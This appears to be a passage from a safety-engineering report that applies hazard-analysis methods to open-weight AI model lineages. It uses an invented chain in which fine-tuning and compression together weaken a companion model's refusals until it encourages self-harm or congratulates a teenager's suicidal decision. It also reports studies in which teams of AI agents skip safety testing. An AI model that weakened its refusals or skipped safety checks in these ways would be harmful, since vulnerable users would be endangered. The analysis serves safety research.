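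For the example chain, an analyst would have to leave the coordinator and the owning organisation blank. The analyst could still write requirements for each party, but the parties would lack the incentive that keeps a platoon together. If the hobbyist retrained the companion model on the developer's corrected version, the benefit would go to users of an app the hobbyist may never have heard of.

### Why communication is not coordination

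Johnson's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, supervised by Leveson, introduces STPA-Coordination, a method for analysing decision-makers whose choices depend on one another. It adds steps to an ordinary STPA for examining how poor coordination could lead to unsafe control. Analysts work through four kinds of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to produce hazardous scenarios and recommendations. Johnson applied the method to the introduction of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and found scenarios and recommendations that the official hazard analysis had not produced. A companion method for investigating accidents gave similar benefits for a 2003 incident in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces.

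Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination differs from communication. Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road coordinate without speaking if both keep to the same side. The hobbyist and the converter, however, could exchange messages every day about a new release and still each assume that the other would test it. Communication gives people information about one another's plans, but to coordinate they have to fit their actions together, which usually means settling who does what and in which order.

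An analyst who looked only for missing messages in the example chain would therefore recommend a mailing list, but one who also considered coordination would ask whether anyone on the list had agreed to act.

Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours modelling one case, in which uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft support a crewed one. That is a modest effort for an aircraft programme with a fixed design. It would be harder to justify for an AI lineage that might gain a new derivative the next day, especially when no one in particular would pay for the work.

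### Unsafe combinations of actions

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extend STPA to controllers that act on the same process. They define nine features of this collaboration. Five concern how controllers work together: coordinating as peers, closing one another's control loops, keeping their understanding aligned, sharing authority and transferring it. The other four are changes in authority, hierarchy, connections and membership during operation. Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these features in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. They found more of the features in designs not yet in service than in existing systems, although their sample was not meant to be representative.

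Their framework also covers controllers with mixed motives and controllers that "meet in field" instead of being designed together. Both descriptions fit the hobbyist and the converter.

The analysts start from a control structure with several controllers and list combinations of control actions, whereas analysts using plain STPA list single actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analysts also list combinations that differ in timing, such as one controller starting an action before another has finished. They keep the combinations that could be hazardous, use the nine features to explain how each might happen, and derive safety constraints.

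Suppose the hobbyist and the converter have become more careful since the earlier analysis. The hobbyist now repeats the developer's refusal tests before publishing the companion model, and the model passes. The converter has tested its compression procedure on the developer's original model, which also passes once compressed. But the hobbyist's changes and the compression each weaken the refusals a little, and together they weaken them too much. The outcomes below are invented to show how the analysis works.

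| Hobbyist fine-tunes | Converter compresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refusals hold |
| Yes | No | Refusals are weaker but pass the tests |
| No | Yes | Refusals are weaker but pass the tests |
| Yes | Yes | The model encourages self-harm in long conversations |

An experienced analyst could find the last row with plain STPA by writing that the converter compresses a model "when fine-tuning has already weakened it", but the procedure does not prompt the analyst to pair the two actions. The earlier analysis listed only one unsafe action for the converter: stopping updates to its files. It did require app makers to test the exact file they intend to run. That test would catch the defect, but only in apps whose makers ran it. An analyst who examines the two actions together can find the problem before any app maker downloads the file.

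The resulting constraint is that nobody may publish a compressed derivative unless someone has tested that exact file. Either party could run the test, but this is also a weakness because each may expect the other to do it.

Timing creates another hazard, which an analyst can easily miss by examining one party at a time. If the hobbyist withdraws a defective companion model while the converter leaves the compressed copies online, the withdrawal appears complete on the hobbyist's page, but app makers can still download the files they use. The hobbyist and the converter need to withdraw their files at the same time.

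The method has limits in this setting. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten controllers with two actions each produce 2²⁰, or about a million. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to manage this growth, but it can only combine controllers and actions that the analyst has entered. Their provision for changing membership helps when a controller joins or leaves a known team, but much less when someone merges the companion model without telling anyone. Listing roles instead of named parties, as in plain STPA, only partly solves this, because the same combination may produce different results depending on the training data and the compression method.

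### Guarantees that software checks when parts are combined

*Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) comes closest to analysing a system with nobody in charge. The thesis concerns machines that are first connected in use, such as a tractor and a baler that can control the tractor's speed. No engineer has approved that particular pair, and neither machine has authority over the other.

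Trapp's solution is the conditional safety certificate. During development, safety experts write down what each machine can guarantee and what it requires of its partners to do so. They usually provide several versions, with stronger guarantees for more favourable conditions. The machines carry these certificates in a form that software can evaluate. When the machines connect, the software compares one machine's requirements with the other's guarantees and runs any checks that are possible only on the combined system. It then allows the connection with the strongest guarantee the conditions support, or rejects it.

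The underlying logic is simple. A guarantee G might hold if

G = (D₁ and D₂ and E₁) or (D₃ and E₂),

where each D is a demand that the partner must meet and each E is evidence that the software gathers on the spot. For example, a tractor might let a baler command its acceleration only if the baler guarantees that the commands will stay within 0.5 metres per second squared of the intended value. The evidence might include a successful self-check and proof that both machines follow the same industry standard.

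Components can therefore carry conditional guarantees, and software can check the conditions when the components are combined. In the example chain, the companion model's certificate might guarantee adequate refusals as long as nobody alters the file. The converter's certificate might guarantee adequate refusals after compression if the input model passed a named test by a certain margin. The app maker's software would load a file only if its conditions were met.

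Trapp acknowledges that safety is not completely modular, which is why the certificates allow for checks on the combined system. The hobbyist and the converter illustrate the difficulty, since their changes can each be acceptable but together make the file unsafe. A certificate for the compressed companion model would need to require a new refusal test, and much of the certificate's value would come from specifying that test and blocking the file until it passed.

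Other requirements are harder to meet. The machines have to share a standard that defines their functions and the ways each can fail, and accredited authorities have to issue the certificates. Trapp states that the method cannot safely connect machines that follow different standards. Farm machinery already had a common standard, but a conversation about self-harm has no equivalent of an acceleration limit. A hobbyist is also unlikely to pay for accreditation. A tractor enforces the check because its manufacturer built it in, but someone running a model at home can choose software without it.

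Trapp also limits these certificates to situations that experts anticipated during development. Machines that adapt in unforeseen ways would have to redo parts of their own safety analysis, which Trapp thinks safety authorities are much less likely to accept. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developer did not foresee, so a certificate for the original weights should normally lapse as soon as someone trains them further.

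### What teams of AI agents lose without a coordinator

Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured what happens when AI agents (language models that carry out tasks using software tools) divide up work that one agent could oversee. In one experiment, the agents shared a goal, as the employees of a company might. In the other, they served different users, which is closer to an open-weight ecosystem.

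*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with the same model for every agent in a team. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These targets conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the entire $100,000 budget. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

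On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, than for a single agent. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. The researchers then tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows the estimated change in safety score compared with an ordinary team, pooled across the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommendations free of misinformation in the other.

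| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | Recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 (not statistically significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Naming a safety lead eliminated the deficit on the sepsis task but barely helped on the recommender. Combining the lead with a specification worked most reliably. Group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it improved Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by about three. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, which is roughly what a norm among hobbyists would do.

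Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Differences in these behaviours accounted statistically for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. However, the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this share is not a proven causal effect. The same explanation also worked poorly for the recommender. Besides its title, the lead had the power to change any file in the project.

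*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents in which each agent served a different user and the team had no shared goal. In 77 scenarios, the agents competed for a computing budget, clinic appointments, a group order or booking, or time to merge software changes before a deadline. The paper compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

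The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not send messages achieved 7%. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Being able to send messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams without a messaging tool succeeded in 81.0% of cases, against 69.5% for teams with one, although both could read shared patient notes. When patients gave their details over several calls and Opus 5 teams failed to book them in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact in 80% of cases. In the group orders and bookings, other agents had nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent that completed the purchase.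 But the message had reached the text that agent was working from when it made the purchase in only 47–67% of cases. These results support the distinction between communication and coordination, because the information often existed, or was on its way, when an agent took the wrong action.

The best remedy varied by task. For the computing budget, having a lead improved results at every team size. For group orders and bookings, letting only a lead check out worked no better than rerunning failed attempts. A software check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 attempts, compared with 46% for rerunning them. In the clinic, giving every agent better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

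Each of these remedies required someone who could appoint a lead, instruct every agent or change the software the agents shared, though none required a permanent boss. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces nobody designed may have no lead or added guidance.

### How far the results apply to organisations

These experiments are weak evidence about the size of any effect among companies and hobbyists. The agents worked for only hours, had no money or reputation at stake and could not leave. Organisations can sign contracts, build trust over years and sue one another. They can also ignore a safety lead, whereas the lead in the sepsis task could rewrite the others' work.

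Groups of AI agents may also fail in ways that groups of people do not. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents and 240 people chose routes after receiving the same warning. More than half of the people averaged journeys of under an hour, and none of the agents did. This is probably because agents running on the same model tend to react alike, so a forecast about other drivers sends them all the same way. Teams of copies of one model, like those Srinivasan and colleagues tested, could have a similar weakness. The hobbyist, the converter and the app maker have different habits and interests, which might make them less likely to make identical mistakes but also make agreement harder to reach.

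The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to real model lineages. Srinivasan and colleagues took diffusion of responsibility from research on people, including studies of bystanders in emergencies and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The steel plant where each department waited for the other to repair a signal is a similar case. So it is reasonable to expect that a refusal test will often go undone when everyone could run it and nobody has to. The experiments cannot show how often this happens in real lineages, or whether an appointed lead would help when the other parties are free to refuse.

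### What the methods still require

The methods differ in how much of a conventional organisation they presuppose.

| Method | Coordinator | Shared purpose | Known membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelsson and Kobetski's extension of STAMP | Yes, with an organisation that owns the whole | Yes, the mission of the combined system | Yes, because the owners help to build the model |
| STPA-Coordination | Not for finding hazards | At least choices that depend on one another | Yes, at least by role |
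| Kopeikin and colleagues' combinations of actions | No | No, since motives may be mixed | By role, with allowance for changes |
| Trapp's conditional certificates | Not when parts are combined, but a standards body and accredited issuers beforehand | Only the function that the parts provide together | No, but every part must follow the common standard |

Examining combinations of actions is best suited to finding hazards in an open-weight lineage, because the analyst needs only a list of roles and what each can do. Conditional certificates are more promising for acting on the findings, because a check at the point of use does not depend on the hobbyist and the converter cooperating with each other. Their main drawback is the preparation, which would involve agreeing on a refusal test, deciding whose results to trust and persuading app makers to reject files without a valid certificate. An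 association of app makers or a large registry could start this without authority over the whole ecosystem, but the certificates would protect only the users of apps that enforced them.

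## Analysing hazards that build up through ordinary adaptation

An analyst who examines combinations of actions looks for a definite moment when something goes wrong, such as the publication of an untested file. Some hazards have no such moment and build up over months as people make small, sensible changes to their work. Safety researchers have developed ways to study this process that start with what people ordinarily do, so the analyst can look for a hazard without first finding someone in charge.

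### Drift toward the boundary of safe operation

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload is more than people will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Inside these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But management pushes for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and these pressures move the work away from the financial and workload boundaries and toward the safety boundary.

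One of Rasmussen's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people on board, which all made the ship less stable. Operations managers had moved the ship to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. These people worked in separate places and at different times, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how all their decisions combined.

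Safeguards can make drift harder to notice. When a system has several, neglecting one has no visible effect, so people have little reason to maintain it. In the example chain, the app maker can omit a check for users in crisis and see nothing go wrong as long as the model's refusals hold. The hobbyist can likewise weaken the refusals as long as apps have such a check. Rasmussen concludes that preventing the act that triggers an accident often just means that another act triggers it later.

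Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people tend to use them up, and thinks that safety campaigns work only while they continue. The better remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, but this requires someone to know where the boundary is. Analysts can often locate it in a power station, but Rasmussen considers how to find it in more loosely organised work an unsolved research problem. Nobody has established how agreeable a companion model can become before it endangers a user in crisis.

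Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed a diagram called an AcciMap to map the decisions behind an accident. It has six levels, from government policy at the top, through regulators, local authorities and companies, to physical events and the surroundings. In one example, a truck left a snowy road and spilled its cargo into a drinking-water reservoir. The lower levels show another truck blocking the road and a boulder at the roadside. The higher levels show the carrier's schedules, the road-maintenance budget and the rules for designing tanks.

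An AcciMap of the example chain could show how the app maker's budget and the registry's listing rules contributed to harm, even though neither party commands the other. The hobbyist, who belongs to no company and answers to no regulator, would be harder to place. Rasmussen also treats risk management as a control task that starts with identifying the controllers. His drift model explains how a hazard can grow without anyone in charge, but his method for managing the hazard assumes that some of the people involved can act.

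### Tracing how ordinary variations combine

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) does not require the analyst to arrange people in levels. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, bases it on the idea that things go right and wrong in much the same way. People make approximate adjustments because instructions never cover every situation and time is short. These adjustments usually work, and they can cancel each other out. Occasionally, several that are each too small to count as a failure amplify one another and produce a large effect, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance. Hollnagel observes that systems of people and technology tend to "grow" instead of following a design, and this fairly describes a model lineage.

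The analyst first describes the activity as a set of functions, each with an output, and then considers how each output might vary. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. An acceptable output is one that the next function can use after some adjustment, and variation spreads through these adjustments. Next, the analyst looks for places where variations could build up, and finally recommends ways to monitor or manage them.

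Each function has up to six aspects. Hollnagel's teaching example is a pot of instant noodles. The input of the function "to wait until tender" is noodles covered with boiling water, and its output is tender noodles. Its time aspect, two to three minutes, is the output of another function, "to read the instructions". Analysts link functions by tracing where each aspect comes from. To keep the model manageable, they treat some functions, such as supplying electricity, as constant background.

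The table describes four functions of the example chain.

| Aspect | To fine-tune the model (hobbyist) | To compress the model (converter) | To run the app (app maker) | To talk to the companion (teenager) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: what starts the function or is transformed by it | Developer's weights | New companion model | Compressed file | Live companion |
| Output: the result | New companion model | Compressed file | Live companion | Conversations |
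| Precondition: what must be true beforehand | Earlier version is popular | Software supports the format | File passes a crisis test | Account is active |
| Resource: what the function needs or uses up | Affectionate dialogue | Computing time | Servers | Free time |
| Control: what regulates the function | Reviews and download counts | Requests for smaller files | Costs and subscriptions | Daily message limit |
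| Time: when or for how long | Monthly | Soon after each release | Continuously | Late evening |

The control row differs from control in STPA because, in FRAM, a plan, a procedure or other people's expectations can regulate a function. The hobbyist's work therefore has a control even though the hobbyist has no controller.

Suppose that this time the hobbyist remains active and everyone has become more careful. The hobbyist tests the refusals before every release. The app maker tests each compressed file in 100-message conversations about self-harm, and hardly any customer's conversation runs past 80 messages. Before each reply, the model rereads the last 200 messages, so it can take account of anything the user said earlier.

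Over the next year, the hobbyist responds to reviews by making each version slightly warmer, and every version passes the tests. The converter produces a smaller file that is cheaper to run, so the app maker raises the daily message limit. To save more money, the app maker has the model reread only the last 120 messages, which is still more than the longest test contains. But customers like the warmer companion, and with the higher limit some of their conversations now reach 150 messages.

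One evening, the teenager mentions self-harm in the tenth message, and the companion responds well by suggesting a helpline. In message 140, the teenager says they have finally made a decision and feel calm about it. The model's context now contains only messages 21 to 140. Without the tenth message, the decision looks like good news, and the companion warmly congratulates the teenager.

No single step in this invented sequence was clearly unsafe. The shorter history would have been adequate for the conversations people had at the start of the year. It became dangerous because a warmer model and a higher limit had made conversations longer. An STPA analyst could record that the app maker failed to repeat its tests at the new length, but would first have to realise that length mattered and had changed. A FRAM analyst is more likely to notice this because FRAM involves tracing how a change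 in one function affects the others.

The app maker could reduce the effect by storing signs of a crisis separately from the conversation. It could also set an alert for conversations longer than those it has tested, which would make Rasmussen's boundary visible. It could do both without the hobbyist's or the converter's cooperation.

### What FRAM added to the study of an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues' results from STECA and STPA concerned unnamed executors and slow decisions. Using FRAM, they also found ways that safeguards working as designed could gradually lose their effect. Staff might grant more exceptions, switch off alerts that had never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged as the volume of work grew. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would weaken several safeguards. Upgrading the model could make monitoring settings out of date overnight. Code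 written by AI agents could also become part of the standard that people and software used to judge later code.

These are possibilities for a company to check. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They also had to set aside FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little, because AI agents are less predictable than that. They recommend that auditors track figures over time, such as the number and age of exceptions to access rules. A single company can collect such figures, but in the example chain the hobbyist's test results, the app maker's conversation lengths and the converter's settings are in three different places.

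In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, safety staff and managers set policies that affected every other function, so one poor change could weaken them all. An open-weight ecosystem has no such policymakers, but a popular base model can have a similar effect on everything built from it.

### Flaws spread by default and fixes do not

Public repositories host millions of models, many of them derived from comparatively few base releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates a derivative before people use it, and that the gap between what evaluators tested and what people run widens with each generation. A flaw in a base model can pass to its derivatives automatically, but a fix usually requires someone to act at every step.

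Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in the code of at least one public project, and traced 419 fine-tuned derivatives. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which had inherited its unsafe file format. In the recurring code patterns they examined, they found no sign that developers verified where a model came from.

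Most of these flaws concern security, such as files that can run hidden code when someone opens them, so the figures give little indication of how often models inherit weak refusals. Some developers may also have added a model before the database flagged it. Still, the results are consistent with the second loss scenario in the example chain, in which a public correction never reaches the app.

A fix is less likely to reach derivatives that are further from the base model. If each party that receives a fix adopts it and passes it on with probability *p*, a derivative *h* hops from the base model receives it with probability *pʰ*. The compressed companion model is two hops from the developer's model, so if *p* = 0.7, it has a 0.7² = 49% chance of receiving the fix. The app maker must also install it, which reduces the chance that the fix reaches the teenager to 0.7³, or about 34%.

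| Chance that each party adopts the fix | 1 adoption | 2 adoptions | 3 adoptions | 5 adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

For a fix to reach 90% of derivatives three hops away, each party would have to adopt it about 97% of the time. A flaw with a 95% chance of surviving each hop would still be present in about 86% of derivatives after three hops. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for real lineages.

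The formula also assumes that the parties' decisions are independent, meaning that one party's willingness to adopt a fix doesn't change the probability that another is willing. This is unlikely, because a widely reported death might prompt every party to act, while an obscure defect might prompt none. If each of three parties is willing to adopt a fix 70% of the time, the chance that all three are willing could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how their decisions are related.

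The parties also adopt fixes at different rates. If the app maker and the converter each adopt 90% of fixes but the hobbyist, who has almost abandoned the project, adopts only 20%, the result falls to 16%. A second route through an independent converter would raise the original 34% to about 45%, although both converters would still depend on the hobbyist.

Reducing the number of parties that must adopt a fix may help more than persuading each party to be more diligent. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that can be applied directly to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. If the app maker applied such a patch, the fix would need one adoption instead of three, and the illustrative probability would rise from 34% to 70%. Each app maker would still have to learn about the patch and choose to use it, and the patch would have to work on that derivative.

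### When many applications fail in the same way

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would. This can happen because everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistakes.

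*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer. Agreement was greater between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the outputs of the same teacher came to share more weaknesses. An analyst who looked only at official lineages could therefore underestimate how much models have in common.

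Shared errors weaken safeguards that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose a companion model misses one crisis in ten, and a separate filter also misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, only one crisis in a hundred will get past both. If the filter runs on a derivative of the same base model and misses the same messages, one in ten will get past both, and the filter will add no protection.

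Consulting more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. This was a legal test, and the rate of shared errors in conversations about self-harm could be quite different.

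Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. They focus on hiring, where the number of jobs is limited. If every employer ranks applicants the same way, as many people find work as when rankings vary, though not necessarily the same people. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate.

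The argument about jobs does not apply to companion apps, because there is no fixed number of users who will come to harm. A flaw in a popular base model can endanger the users of every app built on it, and a teenager who switches apps may meet the same flaw again. The argument about detection applies better, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a base model has learned something about hundreds of derivatives. But the flaw is much harder to eliminate from all of them than from hiring software that one supplier runs for everyone.

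### Small risks that add up across releases

Developers and regulators often judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that can do nothing new adds little by this measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small additions could add up to a large one, so that people accept a dangerous technology without deciding to. If each release raised the total risk by 5%, the risk would double after about 15 releases. The report therefore recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on tolerable risk and compare each addition with that limit.

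Model release is similar to Rasmussen's drift, with developers in place of workers. Each developer can truthfully argue that withholding one model would make little difference because others are already available. But those models are available because earlier developers made the same argument, and nobody can reliably recall those models now.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with existing ones, and that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow. However, it recommends lighter safety measures for models well below the most capable closed ones. Because the best closed models keep improving, a capability that warrants intensive evaluation one year may need only a light check the next, even if it is no less dangerous. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a developer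 that adopts one cannot make others do the same.

### Objections and replies

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, objects that Rasmussen and Svedung's model still describes chains of events at each level and leaves the choice of factors largely arbitrary. The criticism is fair, since two analysts could draw different AcciMaps of the same accident. FRAM has the same weakness, because analysts have to decide which functions to include and which to treat as constant. However, Carlucci and colleagues say that STPA has it too, and they value all three of their methods for making analysts' judgements open to inspection. Leveson agrees with Rasmussen on the main point, that a system can become dangerous through a series of adaptations without anyone deciding to take that risk.

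*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises two other theories of safety. It argues that Charles Perrow was too pessimistic in claiming that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly, because engineers can simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts. It also rejects the view that organisations can avoid accidents mainly by agreeing to put safety first, learning from mistakes and adding backups. Most organisations exist for a purpose other than safety, and employees can do their jobs reliably while making the whole system less safe.

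The last of those arguments supports both FRAM and Rasmussen's model, and none of them is directed at either. The hobbyist, the converter and the app maker in the year-long example all did their jobs reliably. The app maker could also usefully loosen connections by running the crisis filter on an unrelated model, but nobody can redesign the ecosystem as a whole.

Another objection is that these methods do not estimate how likely an accident is. Hollnagel acknowledges that FRAM is more qualitative than quantitative, mainly because there is no accepted way to quantify variability. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because they thought estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. Without likelihood estimates, it is hard to decide which of several possible combinations deserves money and attention. STPA does not estimate probabilities either,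 so this objection is not a reason to prefer it.

In hindsight, almost any accident also looks like the result of drift. Analysts can guard against this by saying beforehand which measurements they expect to change. If the app maker's conversations do not get longer over the year, the predicted hazard is not developing.

The most serious objection for an open-weight ecosystem is that the methods offer little guidance on who should act. Hollnagel's guide contains little on managing variability, the last of FRAM's four steps. Some findings have an obvious recipient, such as the app maker who can monitor conversation length, but others do not. An analyst may show that a flaw has spread to hundreds of derivatives and that a fix will probably reach few of them, but someone still has to find out which derivatives are in use and who maintains them.

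## What can be observed after a model has been copied and modified

Nobody designed a feedback system for the open-weight ecosystem, so information about a derivative has to come from whatever signals exist: its maker's notes, download counts, the weights, the model's replies and users' complaints. These signals reach different people, and some become less informative as others copy and modify the model. An analyst has to combine several to learn which derivatives are in use and whether they are safe.

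### What registry pages record

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the model they started from, which allowed the researchers to draw family trees. One tree, for IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members in five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct children, and the other 128 derivatives all descended from two of them, both fine-tuned models. Anyone trying to spread a correction through this family would need the two fine-tuners' help or a way to bypass them.

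A model's main documentation is its model card, a page that describes its training, intended uses and risks. About 67% of the models had one, with a median length of 238 words. Nearly all models with recorded relatives had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a notice that software had generated some of the text.

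In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child model also had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires distributors to pass on its terms and forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but the records do not show motives.

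In the example chain, the hobbyist might accurately mention the affectionate dialogue in the model card, but could not warn the app maker about weakened refusals because the hobbyist never tested for them.

Download counts are the usual evidence of how widely people use a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. It counts each user at most once a day, but automatic downloads still inflate the figures for old models. For instance, one popular program for running models downloads a small older model whenever its developers test their code. Many of the paper's analyses therefore include only downloads of models less than a year old.

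That filter makes sense for measuring popularity, but even filtered counts reveal nothing about the continued use of private copies like the app maker's.

Intermediaries also hold much of the evidence. Three organisations that mainly repackage models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, while models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%.

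### How quickly use restrictions disappear from view

Some developers attach licence terms to their models that forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how far down a line of derived models an outsider can still see such terms. The researchers collected the public records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between models from tags, model cards and repository names. They then used software to search the licence texts for these prohibitions, and checked its results against 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified. Of the licences the software flagged, 96% contained such prohibitions, and it found 91% of the licences that contained them.

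The share of descendants that still visibly carried a restriction halved about every 1.31 hops. If *h* is the number of hops from the model that first carried the restriction, the fitted curve is

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31).

This gives 59% after one hop, 35% after two and 20% after three. If the example chain were typical and the developer's licence restricted harmful uses, the compressed companion model would have about a 35% chance of still showing the restriction. The curve describes the whole population, and the rate of decline varied between model families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

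Xu and colleagues explain the decline by pointing out that a fine-tuner inherits a model's capabilities with its weights, but somebody has to restate the restriction each time. Merging models adds a complication, because the parents may have conflicting terms. Merged models adopted a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when they had a mix of restrictive and unrestrictive parents, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restrictive. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

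### Whether an outsider can tell which terms apply

Xu and colleagues separately estimated how many derivatives were auditable, meaning that public records were enough to determine which terms applied. They put each model in the first class that fitted it.

| Class | Rule | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model has no recognisable licence of its own | No |
| Ambiguous | An ancestor's licence is missing, or the model merges parents with conflicting terms and there is too little evidence to reconcile them | No |
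| Inconsistent | The model has a permissive licence, but an ancestor's licence belongs to OpenRAIL, a family whose restrictions pass to derivatives | Yes |
| Decidable | None of the above | Yes |

Among 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with restrictions, 38% of those one hop from their source were auditable. The share rose above half at some points between hops two and four, then fell to 26% at hop six and 9% at hop seven. Xu and colleagues define the governance horizon as the distance at which the share first drops to 20% or less, which here was seven hops. A threshold of 40% would put the horizon at one hop. In practice, the low share at one hop is more worrying than the drop at hop seven, because most derivatives are only a few hops from their source.

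After one hop, only 38% of models were auditable, while the decay curve shows 59% still carrying a restriction. These figures measure different properties. A model that repeats its parent's restriction can still be ambiguous because another of its ancestors has no licence information, and a model with a permissive licence can be auditable without carrying any restriction. The samples also differ, because the auditable share counts each descendant once, while the decay curve counts every pairing of a source with a descendant.

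Suppose the hobbyist leaves the licence field blank and the converter enters "MIT". The companion model is then classed as missing and the compressed file as ambiguous. If the hobbyist had also entered "MIT", both would be classed as decidable, or as inconsistent if the developer had used an OpenRAIL licence. Decidable and inconsistent models both count as auditable, so the hobbyist could increase the number of auditable models by choosing a licence that drops the developer's restrictions.

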